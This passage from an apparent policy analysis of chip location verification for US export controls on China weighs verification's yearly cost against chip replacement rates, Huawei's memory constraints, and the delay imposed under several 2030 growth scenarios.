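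Better training algorithms change the value of location verification less than people often assume. If they halve the computing power needed for a given model, a developer who has lost some chips is more likely to have enough left to train it, so verification becomes less useful for keeping China from training a particular kind of model. But each blocked chip could also have trained twice as much, and verification still removes the same share of China's computing capacity. In a race for the best model, developers on both sides would use the freed computing power for larger training runs.

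New algorithms could also help Huawei by reducing the memory speed that models need. Huawei could then build more useful chips without HBM, which would loosen its tightest constraint. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia would benefit from the same advances.

This argument doesn't match the chip supply in December 2026, because Huawei is short of chips and Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments. It is coherent as a forecast, but it depends mainly on legal imports.

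### When verification stops repaying its cost

Let K be the yearly cost of verification and v the value to the United States of keeping one H100e out of China. Verification repays its cost as long as

v × e × (1 − r) × S > K

or, solving for the replacement rate,

r < 1 − K ÷ (v × e × S)

If twice as many chips need tracking by 2030, K rises from $68 million to $88 million. There is no agreed figure for v, but US policy hints at one. When the US government let Nvidia sell H200s to China in 2026, it charged a 25 per cent tariff, or $6,750 on a chip priced at $27,000. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the government apparently values keeping one H100e out of China at no more than $6,750 plus whatever value it places on the benefit to Nvidia. Many in Congress would put v much higher.

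If 2 million H100e are diverted without verification, and verification prevents 21 per cent of that, it is worth its cost until buyers replace 97 per cent of what they lose, assuming each H100e denied to them is worth $6,750. At $1,000 per H100e, the threshold is 79 per cent. If only 500,000 H100e are diverted, the thresholds fall to 88 and 16 per cent. Verification can therefore be a poor investment when little is smuggled, even if buyers struggle to replace what they lose.

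A government that cares about its lead over China would look at the delay instead. For each share, the table gives the time China would need to grow back the supply it lost. This assumes that China's total supply keeps growing at that path's average rate from 2026 to 2030, and that the same share is missing from everything China uses.

| Case in 2030 | Cost per H100e denied | Delay | Yearly cost per day of delay |
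|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | $260 | 3 months | $1 million |
| Roadmap met | $350 | 12 days | $7 million |
| Memory breakthrough | $1,500 | 1.4 days | $60 million |
| Roadmap met, with open legal sales | $6,100 | half a day | $170 million |

The delay falls faster than the share because a country whose supply grows quickly makes up a loss sooner. The argument that verification loses value as China's supply grows is therefore much stronger when value is measured by delay. Verification costs about 60 times as much per day of delay after a memory breakthrough as under slow growth, but only about six times as much per H100e denied.

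With v at $6,750, verification is worth its cost on all three growth paths, though open legal sales bring it almost exactly to break-even. If the true cost of verification were ten times higher, it would be worthwhile only under slow growth or if Huawei met but did not exceed its roadmap.

The threshold could also arrive much sooner than 2030. Chinese memory makers need years to build and fill new factories, but Washington and Beijing could push the replacement rate towards 90 per cent within months by approving sales of the H200s that Nvidia still has in stock.
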